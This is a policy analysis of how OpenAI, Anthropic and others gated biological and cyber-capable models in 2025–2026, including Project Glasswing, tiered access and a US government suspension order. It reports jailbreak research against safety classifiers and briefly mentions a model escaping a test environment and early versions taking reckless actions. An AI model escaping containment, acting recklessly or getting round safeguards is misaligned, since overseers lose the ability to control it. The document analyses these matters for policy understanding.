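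In that work, OpenAI staff tried to misuse the model before anyone else could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained a private copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it web browsing and rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating threats. An attacker with the weights would not use the normal version, so testing only that version would not have shown what an attacker could do.

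OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions the company asked next. The first was whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach the High level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the company's own advanced training methods had not achieved this. The altered model performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High.

The second question was how much risk the release would add. OpenAI ran its biology tests on other open-weight models and found that on most of the tests, at least one of those models scored at or near the level of its own. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological ability available in open models, but would not substantially advance it. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, in August.

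The argument from marginal risk has a weakness here that it would not have for a hosted model. Other developers' releases set the baseline, which can only rise because nobody can recall published weights. At least eight Chinese models appeared in July, so waiting a few weeks may have made gpt-oss look safer without changing the model. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by asking the first question, which does not depend on what others have published.

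The answer to the first question may also leave only a small margin of safety. In July OpenAI had described the models before ChatGPT Agent, including o3, as already "on the cusp" of High, so a model that scores below o3 may still be close to the threshold. Attackers will also have years to develop better training methods and connect gpt-oss to better tools. OpenAI treated a hosted product as High without definitive evidence, but it accepted a finding of "below High" for a release that it could never undo. Requiring a wider margin for the irreversible decision would have been more consistent.

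Still, OpenAI tested the right thing and published its method, which gave other developers a standard to meet. Its tests on other companies' models were also useful because they showed that comparable biological ability was already freely available. By mid-2026 Moonshot had a much stronger model, Kimi K3. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally beat Claude Opus 4.8 in Moonshot's own tests. Opus 4.8 is a later version of the model that Anthropic had first protected. The tests measured general ability rather than biological skill, but if biological skill has risen with the rest, a closed lab's filters protect the public only until someone releases a similar model with open weights.

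### Why the closed labs converged

The leading closed labs adopted similar arrangements because doing so cost them little. Very few customers need detailed help with dangerous viruses, so a lab can block that subject and sell everything else. Anthropic expected its classifiers to add only moderate computing costs and to mistakenly affect only a narrow range of conversations. Vetted researchers could get exemptions. The company still used biology filters in 2026, on Claude Fable 5. Unlike the DALL-E 2 waitlist, a biology filter blocks only certain requests, so a rival's launch gives a lab little reason to drop it.

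The labs also relied on many of the same tests and advisers. All four used versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and SecureBio helped both Anthropic and OpenAI with their assessments. The Frontier Model Forum let developers share the test and organised a meeting of experts that informed Anthropic's view of the threat. The labs' similar findings are therefore weaker evidence of danger than four independent findings would be. If the shared tests exaggerate what novices can do, as the laboratory trial suggests they might, all four labs have probably made the same mistake.

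Regulation can explain only part of the timing. The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, and the legal duties behind it began on 2 August. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should assess several severe risks, including chemical and biological ones. Anthropic had already acted in May under a policy from 2023, although drafts of the code had been public since the previous November. The code is a more plausible explanation for xAI's late report. xAI published the report 18 days after the duties began and mentioned in it that Grok 4 was available in the EU. But xAI did not give the code as its reason, and public criticism may have mattered as much.

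How each lab added filters is better evidence of its safety culture than the decision to add them. Anthropic acted first, while its own trial result was still within the range it considered acceptable. OpenAI followed before it had definitive evidence of the danger, and published how often its filters failed. Google took similar precautions but asked the public to trust them. xAI sold its model before explaining its protections. Publishing a safety report on launch day would have taken xAI little effort, so the delay is stronger evidence of its priorities than the other labs' filters are of theirs.

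## Cyber-capable models, April to June 2026: Anthropic restricts, OpenAI opens tiers

An AI lab can block questions about dangerous viruses and lose few customers, but it would lose many more by blocking questions about software flaws, which programmers and security staff ask every day. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so a lab can't easily remove the hacking ability and keep that general strength. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models with this ability, but they disagreed about who should get access.

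| Date (2026) | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security firms and researchers |
| By 24 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5, to paying ChatGPT users |
| 7 May | OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber, to selected defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, to existing partners |

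Fable 5 came out 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It was available for three days before Anthropic suspended both new models in response to a US government order.

### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour review before staff got access, the company's first such review, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Tests then showed that the model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers.

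One of these flaws had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the problem. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The developers had fixed all of these by the time Anthropic described them.

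Anthropic picked the first users. It named 11 partners in Project Glasswing, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Its terms restricted their use of the model to cybersecurity. It offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Maintainers of open-source software could apply to join. Other organisations spent two months lobbying for access behind the scenes, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

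On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

### How OpenAI verified its users

OpenAI had started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. Individuals verified their identity with a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed (Willison, 2026). Businesses applied through their OpenAI account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). OpenAI's existing models refused fewer security requests from approved applicants.

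The thousands of people OpenAI promised to admit in April were joining this basic level. GPT-5.4-Cyber was for the highest tiers, whose members had to give further proof that they worked in cyber defence. OpenAI had trained it to refuse fewer requests and to find flaws in compiled programs without their source code. Because the model was more permissive, OpenAI began with a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also warned that it might restrict use where it could not see what customers were doing, such as on other companies' platforms or under agreements to keep no records.

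OpenAI then released GPT-5.5, a stronger general model, to subscribers on four paid plans, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) reported. The company described the model's safeguards as its strongest yet, and in May it set out three levels of access.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a publicly known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. A user asks for code that exploits the flaw, to check that a repair works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a practice server to test it on. If the user then asks it to attack a live machine, it refuses, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show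 how it meant the levels to work but don't establish how reliably they did.

Verified users still could not get help with stealing passwords, deploying malicious software or breaking into other people's systems. From 1 June, individuals with access to the most permissive models also had to protect their accounts against phishing, because a criminal who stole a defender's login would gain the same access. An identity check reveals little about a person's intentions, so the scheme also depended on OpenAI noticing misuse afterwards.

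### Whether the capability was the same

The contrast that drew attention in April was partly a difference in the models' capabilities. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, tested an early version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.4 was also in the comparison, so it averaged no more than 16, but the institute had not yet reported on the Cyber version.

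OpenAI opened access to a weaker model the week after Anthropic restricted a stronger one, so two equally cautious labs might have made the same decisions. GPT-5.5 is a fairer comparison because it looked nearly equal to Mythos Preview in early tests. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 for Mythos Preview, and quoted a source who considered GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly on par.

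In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a later version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. The new checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. The checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a harder simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower involves operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

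With only ten attempts each, 6 against 3 is weak evidence that one model is better. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Mythos Preview's three completions of Cooling Tower add to the evidence that it is better, but three is also a small number.

The simulations are also easier than real attacks. The networks are small, the model starts with access to them, and nobody defends them. The model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. However, the tests may understate what the models can do, because the institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), when performance was still improving.

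*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen tests into one index to get a steadier comparison. It found that the version of Mythos Preview given to Glasswing partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, with a range of 1 to 5. Some people who thought the models were equal had looked at the early checkpoint, and others had looked at tests that were too easy to show a difference between them.

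Most of the tests in the index measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at discovering flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no sign that it did better than the AI tools the maintainers had used before.

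By late April, the two labs' best models had similar cyber capabilities. Anthropic's was probably more dangerous in an attacker's hands, which explains some, but not all, of why Anthropic restricted access more tightly than OpenAI did.

### A head start or wider access

Anthropic argued that defenders needed the model before attackers had it. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without effective safeguards. Attackers would then easily find flaws in widely used software. Defenders who had the model first could find and repair those flaws before that happened. Anthropic gave priority to organisations whose code many others rely on because one repair to a web browser or operating system protects everyone who installs it. A general release without adequate safeguards would have given attackers the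 model on the same day as defenders and removed their head start.

OpenAI thought the danger had already arrived, because attackers were experimenting with existing models, which could find flaws and could do more if run for longer. It therefore saw little sense in waiting for one future threshold. It argued that risk depends on the user and the purpose as well as the model, so a lab should use clear criteria to verify as many legitimate defenders as it can. The company did not consider it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

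This objection has some force against Anthropic's method. A town hospital runs software that others wrote, but a Windows patch does not fix problems with the hospital's own passwords or mistakes in its own network. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large companies, and the hospital had no obvious way to join them. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. In April, it had suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work.

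But OpenAI also decided who got access. It wrote the criteria, checked the applicants and kept its most permissive models for a smaller group. The first 17 organisations it named, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), included some of the largest American banks and five of the 11 companies and foundations that Anthropic had named nine days earlier. The main difference was at the lower tiers, where an unknown security researcher with a passport could get useful access from OpenAI under its published rules.

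Epoch distinguishes between finding flaws and exploiting them. If public models can already find most of the flaws, then withholding Mythos Preview harmed excluded defenders less than it seems to have done, and it denied attackers help with exploitation, the skill in which the model was furthest ahead. But defenders also lose help with building exploits, which is a good way to prove that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to this. Small teams with many suspected flaws and no time to check them need that help most.

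### What the labs' own rules required

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card that its decision not to offer the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under the third version of that policy, and it concluded that catastrophic risks of the kinds the policy covers remained low. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic believed, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk would stay low even after a general release.

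Anthropic withheld its best model even though its own rules would have allowed a sale. An observer can learn more about Anthropic's priorities from that choice than from obedience to a written rule. The footnote also made the decision harder to dismiss as routine compliance.

OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model rated High in cybersecurity, which is below Critical, once it considered its safeguards sufficient. It had given GPT-5.4 that rating, and Tech Jack Solutions quotes OpenAI's documentation giving GPT-5.5 the same one. In April, OpenAI judged that its current kind of safeguards was sufficient for broad deployment, and it expected versions of them to be sufficient for stronger future models. It followed its procedure, but the procedure left the main judgement, whether the safeguards were sufficient, to OpenAI.

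The lack of a rule also hurt Anthropic's credibility. If Anthropic had set a threshold, outsiders would have known what had to change before the public could have the model. Anthropic said only that it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it didn't say how low their failure rate had to be. It could decide for itself when it had met that condition, as OpenAI had with GPT-2 and DALL-E 2.

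The restriction did not apply to Anthropic's own employees, who had used the model since February. During that period, early versions occasionally took reckless actions, which the company later described. Anthropic concluded from this experience that its safety processes had problems. A lab worried about outside hackers can reasonably trust its staff, but it also benefits from using a strong model on its own projects while competitors and customers wait.

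### What Glasswing found and how much was patched

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on the project, reports that Cloudflare, which carries a large amount of internet traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Most partners had not published details, because describing a flaw before users install the fix helps attackers.

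Anthropic gave fuller figures for its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage reached by 22 May | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected, by Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws of any severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
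| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include 175 that Anthropic reported at maintainers' request without checking them first, relying on the model's estimate of their severity.)

About nine in ten of the suspected flaws that people checked were real. The model often overrated their severity, and only 62% of those it had rated high or critical were that serious. If the same share holds for the unchecked ones, Anthropic had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software.

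Maintainers had patched one in seven of the flaws reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Anthropic expected the share patched to rise because its policy gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. It may also have missed some repairs that nobody announced. Anthropic admitted it was adding work to an overloaded system. Many maintainers are volunteers. Several said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

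The slow repairs weaken the argument for giving defenders a head start, which helps only if they fix flaws before attackers find them. Finding thousands more flaws adds little if nobody has time to deal with them, and a rival model may soon find the unrepaired ones too. The slow repairs also weaken the case for opening the model to everyone, since more searchers would have sent still more reports to the same volunteers.

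Meanwhile, ordinary models were contributing to many repairs. Anthropic's Claude Security, which used the publicly available Opus 4.7, helped companies patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI said its own tool, Codex Security, had contributed to over 3,000 fixes of serious flaws by mid-April. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 75. Companies using Claude Security were repairing their own code, which is quicker than persuading a stranger to repair theirs, and the 75 excludes fixes Glasswing's partners made to their own products. But the Claude Security and Codex Security figures support OpenAI's view that defenders could do a great deal with the models they already had.

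Epoch looked for an effect of the new models in public records. In April 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had just given Glasswing participants up to $100 million worth of free searches for flaws, and OpenAI was also paying for searches, so an older model with the same budget might have produced much of the increase.

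### Why Anthropic released Fable 5

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. On 2 June it wrote that it had not yet developed them. A week later it announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names with different protections. Classifiers check whether requests to Fable 5 concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). If a request does, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. Those who already had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity protections lifted.

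Passing a request to a weaker model annoys users less than refusing it, but it protects the public only if the weaker model can't do the damage. On one test of complete attacks listed by Epoch, Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for Mythos 5. Axios therefore overstated the model's limits when it reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The fallback cuts the success rate on that test by about half, and Opus 4.8's own safeguards have to block the attacks it can still complete.

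Anthropic presented much evidence for the classifiers. Outsiders it paid to look for universal jailbreaks found none in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent harmful requests about cyberattacks, some with 30 publicly known tricks for getting past the defences, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. To help catch them, it began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, including that of business customers.

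The two statements can be reconciled, although the reversal within a week looks suspicious. On 2 June Anthropic said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. Fable 5 did not solve that problem, since its safeguards were strong but imprecise. Its classifiers blocked broadly and sent most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

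That explanation raises the question of why Anthropic could not have released a broadly blocked model in April. Training and testing classifiers takes time, and the company had said from the start that it would first try new ones on a less dangerous Opus model. Yet the testing behind the June announcement must have been well under way when Anthropic wrote that the safeguards did not exist, and readers of that statement could not have guessed how close the release was.

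In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, as saying that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Nolan also noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. A company about to go public wants its best product on sale, and GPT-5.5 had been available to OpenAI's customers for more than six weeks. Both facts gave Anthropic a reason to judge its safeguards adequate in June instead of August, though neither shows that the safeguards were inadequate.

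After the launch, the two companies' arrangements looked much alike:

| User | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Any paying customer | GPT-5.5, which refuses risky security requests | Fable 5, which passes them to Opus 4.8 |
| Verified security worker | GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals | Weaker Claude models with some safeguards lifted |
| Selected defender | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Mythos 5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic still differed most in the middle row. OpenAI let verified workers use its strongest general model for security tasks. Anthropic planned a similar programme for Mythos 5 but had not given a date.

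### Marketing, scarce chips and large customers

Sam Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". This was a common suspicion, similar to the complaints about GPT-2. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way of saying "most powerful". Anthropic had given skeptics some memorable material, including a story about the model escaping from a closed test environment and emailing a researcher who was eating a sandwich in a park. After Fable 5 came out, Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathized with the cynics, since a model supposedly too dangerous for the public had been released, with guardrails, in two months.

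The announcement was surely good publicity. It linked Anthropic's name with those of the world's largest technology companies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned banks about the model. But the British institute's tests and Epoch's index both support Anthropic's central claim of an unusual advance, at least in developing exploits. Outside evidence gives less support to any suggestion that Mythos Preview was uniquely able to find flaws. The June launch was consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it hoped to release similar models once it had better safeguards.

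Big Technology also asked whether the talk of danger was covering for a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic did lack capacity. Its annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, to over $30 billion in April. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes Dario Amodei hoping that the company's 80-fold growth would not continue because it was "too hard to handle", and describes a deal to use an entire data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Even in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra for the model until the company had more capacity.

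Mythos Preview was also expensive. Once the free credits ran out, Anthropic would charge partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Fable 5. If those prices reflect what the models cost to run, the same chips could have served far fewer people in April than in June.

However, a shortage does not explain the form of the restriction. A lab with too few chips can raise its price, limit each customer's use or admit people gradually, and Anthropic used the first two methods with Fable 5. In April it instead turned away customers who would have paid and gave partners free capacity. At the listed prices, $100 million buys between 800 billion and 4 trillion tokens, depending on the mix of input and output. A shortage also would not have led Anthropic to restrict its partners to using the model for security.

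The chip shortage does affect how much Anthropic gave up. If its chips would have been busy anyway serving other Claude models to paying customers, two months without general sales of Mythos Preview cost it much less than the model's abilities suggest. The decision is better evidence of caution than OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, but how much Anthropic gave up is unknown.

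Glasswing also had commercial value. Its partners included businesses that could become large customers for the model at those prices, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sold access to Claude through their cloud services. Axios described selective access as the best of both worlds for Anthropic and OpenAI, which could earn money from their models' hacking skills while keeping those skills from criminals. Security companies outside the programmes had to compete with rivals inside them. A lab could therefore prefer a closed group even if it cared little about safety, although a general release would probably have earned Anthropic more if it had had enough chips.

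Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* reproduces a post from 30 April in which Altman announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to "critical cyber defenders". This made his criticism harder to sustain, because OpenAI was now keeping a model from the public over what people might do with it, and deciding which defenders could have it.

The two restrictions differed, though. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be significantly more capable. Its paying customers already had access to the underlying capability, limited by refusals and monitoring, while Anthropic's could not use Mythos Preview even for harmless tasks. OpenAI took the risk of relying on its safeguards in April. Anthropic waited until June to take much the same risk with a stronger model, with broader filters and a longer record of tests.

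## Cyber-capable models, June to December 2026: governments step in and OpenAI holds back

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Until then, American labs had decided for themselves who could use their newest models. Over the next three months, the government also delayed an OpenAI model, and OpenAI chose to delay a later one.

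| Model | First outside access (2026) | What held it back | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June, the public | Commerce Department order, 12 to 30 June | 1 July, worldwide |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, Glasswing partners | The same order, eased on 26 June | None by 9 July, when only selected US organisations had it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June, about 20 customers | Government request | 9 July, the public |
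| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, selected organisations | OpenAI's decision | From 4 September, paying users, without the most advanced cyber abilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | OpenAI's decision | Cancelled |

### A voluntary order and a compulsory one

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with officials. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

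By its own terms, the order does not authorise any compulsory licence for releasing a model. This wording limited what agencies could do under the order but did not affect their other powers, including the Commerce Department's existing power to control exports.

The voluntary procedure also did not exist yet when Fable 5 came out. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned launch several times and heard no objection. Two days later Anthropic made the stronger claim that it had received explicit approval, while administration officials accused it of failing to honour the order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Because there was no settled procedure, neither side could point to a step that Anthropic had completed or skipped.

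### How Fable 5 went offline

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models, not just Anthropic's.

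The next day officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, then gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about ten that night nobody could use the models.

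Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller defence at the end of the month. The company's classifiers deliberately block many harmless requests, to leave a margin of safety around the harmful ones. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests inside that margin. Nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

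Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor because other models could do the same work without the technique. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Outside experts largely agreed with Anthropic, which was defending its own product. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, said the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders ask every day. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk beyond those that other public models present. The government's letter gave no technical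 details that might have answered these experts.

A source familiar with the administration's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude as much as the flaw, and said there would have been no order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Either way, Anthropic kept selling a model that officials had asked it to withdraw. It may have done so because it was confident in its tests, or because it had just filed to go public and did not want to lose its best product.

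### The return of Anthropic's models

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, returned first because the government could approve its few users by name.

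Anthropic added a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, and admitted that it would also interrupt more ordinary coding. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that users complained within days that the model was more restricted than before. By its own account, Anthropic made its product worse to block something that several weaker models would do anyway. Government pressure explains that change better than any new belief about the danger.

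Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its strongest models, tell them about serious jailbreaks and set aside computing capacity for their tests. The Commerce Department cited such promises when it lifted the controls, and it reserved the right to reimpose them, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft considers how much a technique adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires and how easily others could learn it. The first criterion is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, and Amazon's discovery would have scored near zero on it if Anthropic's tests were right.

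Foreign members of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had just expanded abroad, lost the most. Quartz (2026) reported that on 9 July only a narrow set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5, and that Anthropic was still negotiating to readmit the others.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship, on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI had planned a broad release, but the government asked it to begin with a small group whose names officials had seen, and it agreed. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, businesses and defenders.

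The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The Decoder reported that the department approved a public launch after the extra tests. Sol went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement. The written standards the executive order had called for still did not exist.

OpenAI's own rules did not require the delay. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below Critical, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework. In the announcement, OpenAI also justified the phased release on safety grounds, saying that tests can't capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. But it said the small group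 was the government's idea, so the 13-day delay is weak evidence about the company's own caution.

### Why only Anthropic faced an order

On 22 June, while both of Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI gave trusted defenders the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* noted that only Anthropic was under an order, even though OpenAI was expanding its work with organisations in the European Union and seven countries, including South Korea. The White House did not respond to Axios' questions.

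Officials gave capability as their reason. On 13 June one of them had told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The CyberGym scores seem to contradict this, but CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw, which is easier than finding several new ones and combining them into an attack. Four days after the GPT-5.5-Cyber release, OpenAI described Sol, a newer model, as "competitive with Mythos Preview" on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development. If Sol was roughly level with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, then GPT-5.5-Cyber was probably behind it. The official may well have been right about exploit development, the most dangerous skill.

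Differences in access alone do not explain which models the order covered. Anyone could buy Fable 5, while OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber only to defenders it had checked. But the order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners, and did not cover the ordinary GPT-5.5, which was on general sale and could find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

A dispute over foreign partners fits the facts better. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on The Washington Post, report that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. News reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. According to a source close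 to the lab, Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked, but the White House had already threatened export controls over the matter. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

Bad relations between Anthropic and the administration probably made a compromise harder. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. One administration official said after the order, "They screwed us." The White House said the order was completely unrelated to the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI got on much better with the administration, yet Sol was restricted too, which also suggests that hostility was not the whole explanation. Still, the letter to Anthropic threatened criminal penalties, while OpenAI got only a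 request.

Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing Mythos as too dangerous for the public. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus: "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." David Sacks, an adviser to the president, recalled Dario Amodei coming to Washington in April and more or less announcing that he had built a cyber weapon. If these critics are right, every lab has a reason to say less about its models' dangers, because a frank lab can expect harsher treatment than one that says little.

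The argument over foreign partners explains the most, because it accounts for the use of export law, the inclusion of Mythos 5 and the NSA's pressure before anyone had reported a jailbreak. Amazon's report then provided the occasion to act. But much of this history comes from anonymous officials and company sources, and each side was trying to shift the blame.

### The August slowdown

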